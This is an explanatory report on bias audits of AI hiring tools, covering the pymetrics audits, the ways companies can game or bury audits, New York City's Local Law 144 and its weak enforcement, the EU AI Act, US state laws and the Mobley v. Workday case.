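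Wilson and colleagues decided against working for free because they feared setting a precedent that would exclude auditors who couldn't afford to work unpaid and exploit the graduate students who do much of the work. Instead, pymetrics paid a grant to their university, Northeastern, before seeing any findings, and the auditors put the contract and budget online. Because it paid in advance, the company couldn't withhold the fee after a bad result, but an auditor who hoped for another contract might still have wanted to please it.

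Lam and colleagues list stronger safeguards. Regulators could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, make auditors legally liable for false assurances, or choose the auditor themselves. Having regulators choose would address opinion shopping most directly, because a company could still pay for the audit but couldn't pick the auditor.

A company can also bury an unfavourable audit. Confidentiality clauses often keep both the results and the methods from the public. The AI Now Institute warns that a company with the right to review a paper before publication may claim that a critical finding is itself a trade secret. (Some laws leave publication largely to the company, as New York City's does for hiring tools.)

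The two pymetrics studies show how a contract can limit this power. Wilson and colleagues promised to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly, and kept the final say over their report. Under the later agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could have only confidential information removed. It could also ask for another 30 days to apply for a patent, and could have the paper describe any repairs it had made in response to negative findings.

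These terms gave pymetrics no veto over the findings, but either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. If pymetrics had become nervous, it could have ended the research before there was anything to publish. A better contract would guarantee access until the researchers finish.

Outside assessors of AI safety may also see evidence that the public can't. The nonprofit METR assessed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), drawing on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, which helps readers see what they can't check for themselves.

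### Two studies of one vendor

In 2021, Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, which the company paid for. Five years later, Bommasani and colleagues reported adverse impact against Black applicants at about a tenth of the positions they tested. The two teams examined different things, so the differing results alone don't show that the funding influenced the first audit.

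| | 2021 audit | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company's process enforce the four-fifths rule before a model goes into use? | Whom did the models recommend in practice, position by position? |
| Material | Code and records for seven models, with full data for one | 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions |
| People in the bias test | A reference group from the company's database, usually over 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each protected group | People who applied for each position and reported their race |
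| Left out | Results after launch; combinations of race and sex; whether the games predict job performance | How pymetrics developed the models; job performance; whom employers hired |

The company supplied the seven models. It chose five at random from work completed in the previous six months and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The auditors gave most of their attention to the seventh, which came with its data.

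The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data about a client's employees. When they looked for places where human error could defeat the process, they found that a data scientist could put a model into use without testing it, because Pymetrics' systems didn't repeat the test automatically. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard.

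Finally, the auditors examined how pymetrics filled in missing game results. The company used the median across all players, although some groups had more missing results than others and played the games differently. When the auditors tried more accurate methods, the model still passed.

Both studies can be right, because a model may select demographic groups at similar rates in a large reference group but at very different rates among applicants for one job. Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk and said they couldn't directly check whether the reference group was representative. They were partly reassured by the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and withdrew any that failed, but they had agreed not to audit that retesting. The 2026 study examined what their audit had left out, the models' results among real applicants. It doesn't prove that the retesting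 failed, because pymetrics may have withdrawn some of the models after those applications.

The 2021 sample was also small. The later study found adverse impact in 10.6% of positions. If the same share of models were faulty, a random sample of seven models would include no faulty ones about 46% of the time (0.894⁷).

Auditors also need to check what a company tells them. Pymetrics told the 2021 auditors that over 75% of players completed its survey on sex and race, but in the later data, race is missing for 60% of applicants. Both figures could be correct if many employers didn't allow the questions, but an auditor who heard only the first would have trusted the data too much.

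Neither paper shows that payment changed a result. If the company influenced the outcome, it more likely did so through the audit's scope. Before the audit began, both sides agreed that the auditors wouldn't question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test for bias against combined groups such as Black women. The reasons were that regulators had proposed the rule and that adjusting models for combined groups carried the legal risk described earlier. As computer scientists, the auditors also felt unqualified to judge the games. Even so, readers judging how much an audit proves should ask who set its scope as well as who paid for it.

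### How a company can game an audit

A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them fairly and treat everyone else as before. Hundreds of nearly identical résumés from one new account, for example, are easy to spot. The auditor can disguise the queries, as in the language-model tests described earlier, or compare the answers with decisions about real applicants.

A company that supplies records for an audit can leave some out. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 200 of 500 from group B, rates of 50% and 40%. If the company removes 100 rejected applicants from group B, that group's rate rises to 200 out of 400, or 50%, and the gap disappears. An auditor could catch this by comparing the number of records with the employer's own count of applications.

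A vendor can also mislead an auditor by choosing which models to show. If it has 100 models and ten are faulty, it can easily find seven good ones to present. The auditor should instead get a full list and choose from it. The auditor would need to draw 25 models at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one.

As a precaution, Wilson and colleagues didn't tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They also watched an employee build and launch a model to check that the company used the code it had given them. They still had to assume that pymetrics was acting in good faith.

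Ajarra and Basu try to do without that assumption. They imagine a company that follows the audit and falsifies some answers when the auditor's estimate of the disparity looks bad. Their method works as follows:

1. Before asking anything, the auditor sorts the possible queries into sets of similar cases.
2. Whenever the auditor wants an answer about one pair of applicants, they submit many similar pairs from the same set.
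3. The auditor treats the most common answer as the true one.

This works if misleading answers are in the minority. Let p be the highest probability that the company falsifies any given answer, and ρ the highest probability that a similar pair would honestly get a different answer. The chance of a misleading answer is then at most

β = p + ρ − pρ

and the number of similar pairs that the auditor has to submit for each answer is

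R = 2 ÷ (1 − 2β)² × ln(2N ÷ δ)

where N is the number of queries that would be enough if the company were honest, and δ is the risk of failure that the auditor accepts. Suppose N is 100, δ is 5%, and similar pairs always get the same honest answer. If the company falsifies 10% of its answers, the auditor needs 26 pairs for each one. If it falsifies 40%, the auditor needs 415, or about 41,500 for the whole audit.

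The method requires β to be below one half. This doesn't follow from p being below one half, although the paper treats it as a consequence. For example, if p and ρ are both 0.4, β is 0.64.

In an experiment on the COMPAS data, the simulated company tried to falsify answers with a probability of 40%. The average error in the estimated disparity rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the company never hid the disparity in five runs. A rival method, which reconstructs the model and measures its bias, made no error when the company was honest, but under attack its error rose to 0.074 and the company hid the disparity in 20% of runs. The researchers trained the models themselves on public datasets, so they haven't tested the method against a real company that wants to hide bias.

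The main weakness is the assumption that the company lies less than half the time. A company that recognises every audit query can lie every time, and taking the most common answer will make the auditor more confident in the lie. If the answers are exactly what a fair model would give, no statistical method can detect the lying from the answers alone. The auditor needs either other evidence, such as records of real decisions, or a law that punishes false answers.

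Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that secrecy also conflicts with reliability. Giving an auditor only the difference between two decisions reveals less about the model, but it also leaves the auditor with less information to compare with what happened to real people.

### Cost and the lack of agreed standards

So many queries would make audits more expensive, and auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* already considered cost one of their main barriers. Lam and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach they call indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence against fixed criteria. This suits organisations with hundreds of algorithms and their own audit staff. Lam and colleagues also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be less impartial about the quality of their own work.

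They accept that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only reads documents would also struggle to notice that the company had removed 100 rejected applicants from its data. A sensible compromise would be for the auditor to repeat a few of the company's tests, chosen at random, using records straight from the employer.

Even a well-funded audit means little if the auditor can choose the criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to look for "systemic risks" to fundamental rights. That phrase is so broad that the company or its auditor can concentrate on the least embarrassing risks. According to the AI Now Institute, the consultancy Deloitte proposed using its own methods because the law didn't specify any.

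As a remedy, Lam and colleagues propose the "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of checkable conditions. For hiring tools, their list requires the company to define what counts as being selected, disclose impact ratios, and assess the risks of bias. The company must also name someone responsible for disparate impact and show that this person does the work.

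Findings under one condition are meant to guide how the auditor applies the others. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the impact ratio measures who reaches that page, because groups with equal average scores could still appear there at very different rates.

### Do audits give false assurance?

Some critics think that a bad audit is worse than none. The German Marshall Fund calls the danger "audit-washing", in which a company takes credit for being examined without fixing anything. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google during the same period, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessment used Google's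 own goals as the measure instead of an outside standard.

A critical audit can also achieve little if nobody can enforce its recommendations. After pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a review of its civil rights record. The auditors' 89-page report, published in 2020, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. The auditors were independent enough to criticise their client, but nobody could require Facebook to adopt the rest.

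The AI Now Institute argues that audits leave underfunded researchers, or the communities being harmed, to find the harm while the companies responsible keep control of the evidence. It also fears that governments will settle for audits instead of restricting what companies may do. Big technology companies have promoted their own auditing tools and supported voluntary rules, which is consistent with this fear but doesn't show that stricter laws would otherwise have passed.

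People who want to model AI audits on financial ones accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. To counter audit-washing, the German Marshall Fund proposes settling who conducts audits, what they cover, and why and how they are done. Lam and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and making results public. A financial auditor gives one of four standard opinions on a company's accounts, and investors know what each one means. If the auditor can't reach a view, they issue a "disclaimer of opinion" and explain why. AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent, so readers may not know what a "pass" means or what to do about a failure.

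The financial model partly answers the complaint about burdens, because the company pays for the audit instead of leaving volunteers to find its mistakes. But this payment makes auditors depend on their clients again. In finance, regulators and strict independence rules limit this problem, and Lam and colleagues point out that those rules have a two-century history. Companies could adopt the language of financial auditing long before anyone builds the institutions needed to make AI audits trustworthy.

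Financial auditors also have accounting rules to apply, whereas people still disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. The financial audit model should therefore work best for narrow questions with a settled test, such as whether a company calculated the impact ratio correctly for each job. It is much less suited to a very large platform. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were too widespread and varied.

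The AI Now Institute sees more promise in inspections by regulators investigating a possible breach of a specific law. Australia's competition regulator, for instance, examined Trivago's algorithm in its case against the travel website. A regulator doesn't depend on fees from the company it inspects and can combine technical tests with testimony from executives. But such inspections cost public money and require a law that already defines the harm.

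## Have laws that require bias audits worked?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it began enforcing the law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Few employers have published audits since then. The studies of the law count audits and notices, so they can't show whether the law changed whom employers hire.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, applies to any "automated employment decision tool". This means software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about people, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The law covers hiring and promotion in the city, including the early screening of applicants.

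An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool assesses.

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out the calculations. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it produces scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group who score above the median for all applicants. The auditor compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, though the EEOC's guidance doesn't require comparing the combinations. The published summary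 must give the source of the data, the figures for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe between about $182,000 and $546,500. Failing to notify applicants is a further violation.

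### What an audit can leave out

The law uses the race, ethnicity and sex categories from a federal report on employees, so auditors don't have to test for bias by age or disability. They also don't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance.

The law also sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that employers don't have to act on the results, even if these suggest a disparate impact. In one of the rule's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The figure for Asian women is based on only 12 people, and the rule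 doesn't require the auditor to report how uncertain it is.

The scoring rate can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people apply from each of groups A and B, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are from group A, then 16% of group A and 4% of group B get an interview. The ratio between those rates is 0.25, but the required calculation doesn't show it.

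An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In another of the rule's examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, and the auditor could omit it because they are just 17 of about 2,600 applicants.

Employers can share an audit that combines data from several companies, even if those companies used the tool for different kinds of job. The pymetrics study showed that pooling data can hide disparities in individual positions. If there isn't enough real data, perhaps because employers didn't ask applicants their race, the auditor can't infer anyone's demographic group but can use test data instead. The agency requires only that the summary explain where the test data came from.

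*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave other important decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to Gerchick and colleagues (2025), even some auditors who do this work have argued that the required audit isn't a full evaluation of a hiring tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* they list the law's data rules, choice of groups and measures among the problems they met.

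Applicants gain less from the notices than the law's wording suggests. The law requires a notice to let them request an alternative selection process, but under the agency's rule, employers don't have to provide one. Some lawyers still describe the provision as a right to opt out. An employer can also meet the notice requirement with a general statement on its careers page.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

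The agency's rule gives "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives a score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, even if the score keeps thousands of people from getting an interview. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to report that decision to anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion".

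This makes it very hard to measure compliance. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The 373 employers with no audit report that the students could find may include some that used no such tool, some that decided the law didn't cover them, and some that broke it, and an outsider can't tell which are which. The study therefore can't show that only 18 of the employers complied, which is what PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported.

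The researchers also found that locating an audit on a company's website was often difficult and slow, so even a published audit may not help someone applying for many jobs. Groves and colleagues counted 19 audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, which is still a small total.

### What the State Comptroller found

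In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the agency's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. One company could account for several violations, so the total doesn't show how many of the 32 companies may have broken the law.

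The agency had chosen the 32 from lists of employers already known to have published an audit. Neither review could show how many employers had ignored the law altogether.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find those employers but received hardly any. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, nine never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

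Better call handling might not produce many more complaints, because the agency asks people for the name and type of the tool. An applicant is unlikely to know either if the employer never sent a notice, so the most serious violations are especially hard to report.

The agency's head at the time had warned the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first". The city's technology office was available to help, but the Comptroller found that the agency hadn't consulted it about possible violations.

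The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not reassuring given how little it had looked. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, use the technology office's expertise and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

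### New York City in 2026

The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the agency more money and staff, that the agency has a new research and analytics division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech before he appeared at a City Council hearing in October 2026.

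These changes address two of the agency's main excuses, its lack of money and expertise. It isn't clear how much of the new effort will go to audits of hiring tools, since the agency's recent initiatives are mostly about what companies charge consumers. Law firms have been predicting tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 since January, but they also sell advice on complying with it.

Local Law 144 hasn't become broader. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but it doesn't amend the earlier law.

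### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more stages of a hiring tool's life than New York's law does, but relies more on companies to check themselves. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. Article 72 requires developers to keep collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after they sell it. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Employers must also monitor the tools they use.

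Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a hiring tool normally assesses the tool's compliance itself before selling it, without an outside auditor. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as "predominantly self-regulatory". A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms.

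Article 10 doesn't specify which measure of disparity to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which could make the duty more specific. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, developers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that it covers.

None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. The new date for the group of high-risk systems that includes hiring tools is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. It is therefore too early to tell whether Europe's approach works better than New York's.

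### American states and the federal government

Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on AI in hiring that don't require audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed the rules on how to do so.

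Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees which tool they use, what it is for, and what personal data it analyses. Earlier versions of the bill also required employers to tell people about their right to opt out of data processing and to state the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but legislators removed both requirements. Employers don't have to test for bias, but a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider any testing they have done.

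| Law | Start date for hiring tools | Independent bias audit | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced from July 2023 | Every year | Publish the results; notify applicants |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Not required | Avoid discriminatory effects; notify employees |
| Connecticut, SB5 | October 2027 | Not required | Notify applicants and employees |
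| EU, AI Act | December 2027 | Not normally required | Examine data for bias; monitor; report serious incidents |

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind much of this testing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the doctrine to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact in hiring software. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the federal government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

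Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the doctrine applies the right test to any screening tool, which is whether the tool measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 doesn't include this test.

An executive order can change what federal agencies do, but it can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring their own cases. New York City modelled its audit formula on the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines but wrote it into its own rule, so the city's audits can continue even if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines as planned.

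### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched private case is against Workday, a vendor whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. New York's Local Law 144 lets auditors ignore age and disability, and it doesn't require vendors to have their tools audited.

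In May 2025 the federal court in northern California let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this is a preliminary step with a lenient standard, and that employers typically ask the court to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday told the court employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period. The case could therefore become large, but the figure doesn't separate out the applications that the AI rejected. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join.

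Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken this view, while the California court took the opposite one in 2017. The age claim could therefore fail on a point of law even if the software did disadvantage older people.

The court ruled on other parts of the case on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the court allowed claims under California's discrimination law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Under that law, a vendor can be liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not. If this reasoning stands, applicants from other states may be able to sue Californian vendors under Californian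 law.

The court also let one applicant pursue a claim that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. It dismissed another applicant's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, which the plaintiffs still have to prove more than three years after the case began.

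### Why has New York's law achieved so little?

Poor enforcement is the best-documented explanation. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the fine for a year without one would be $182,000. An employer trying to minimize its costs would pay for the audit only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 11%. The real chance was probably far lower, since there were two complaints in two years and almost no independent searches for violations.

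Publishing an audit could be riskier for an employer than ignoring the law. Local Law 144 preserves people's right to sue, so an employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.58 may be giving rejected applicants evidence to use against it. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to publish nothing or to decide that the law doesn't cover them. The published audits are therefore likely to make hiring software look fairer than it is.

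Stricter enforcement would help only up to a point. An inspector can fine an employer that relies on a score alone and has no audit, but employers can avoid the law by giving the score slightly less weight. To dispute an employer's claim that it did so, the inspector would need records of how recruiters made their decisions. Even if every employer complied, they could publish large disparities without changing how they hire.

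Opponents of audit mandates conclude more broadly that such laws burden employers without helping applicants. New York's experience partly supports this. Employers have to pay for a new audit every year, even if nobody reads it. Applicants can't easily find the audits, insist on another selection process, or learn from a pooled ratio how the tool treats people who apply for a particular job.

A vendor can arrange one audit for many customers, which reduces the burden of complying. But a shared audit is less useful because it combines data from different employers and jobs. Testing each position separately and checking whether the tool predicts job performance would be more informative, but would cost more.

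The critics are right that New York City's law has shown little benefit, but it is a poor test of audit mandates in general. The city let employers decide whether they were covered, required only a narrow calculation, attached no consequences to the result and hardly checked whether anyone had done it. A law without these weaknesses might still fail, but we can't infer that from New York's results.

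The city could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why the law doesn't apply. This inexpensive change would at least make compliance measurable. Inspectors could check a random sample of the statements, and researchers could distinguish exempt employers from those that ignored the law.
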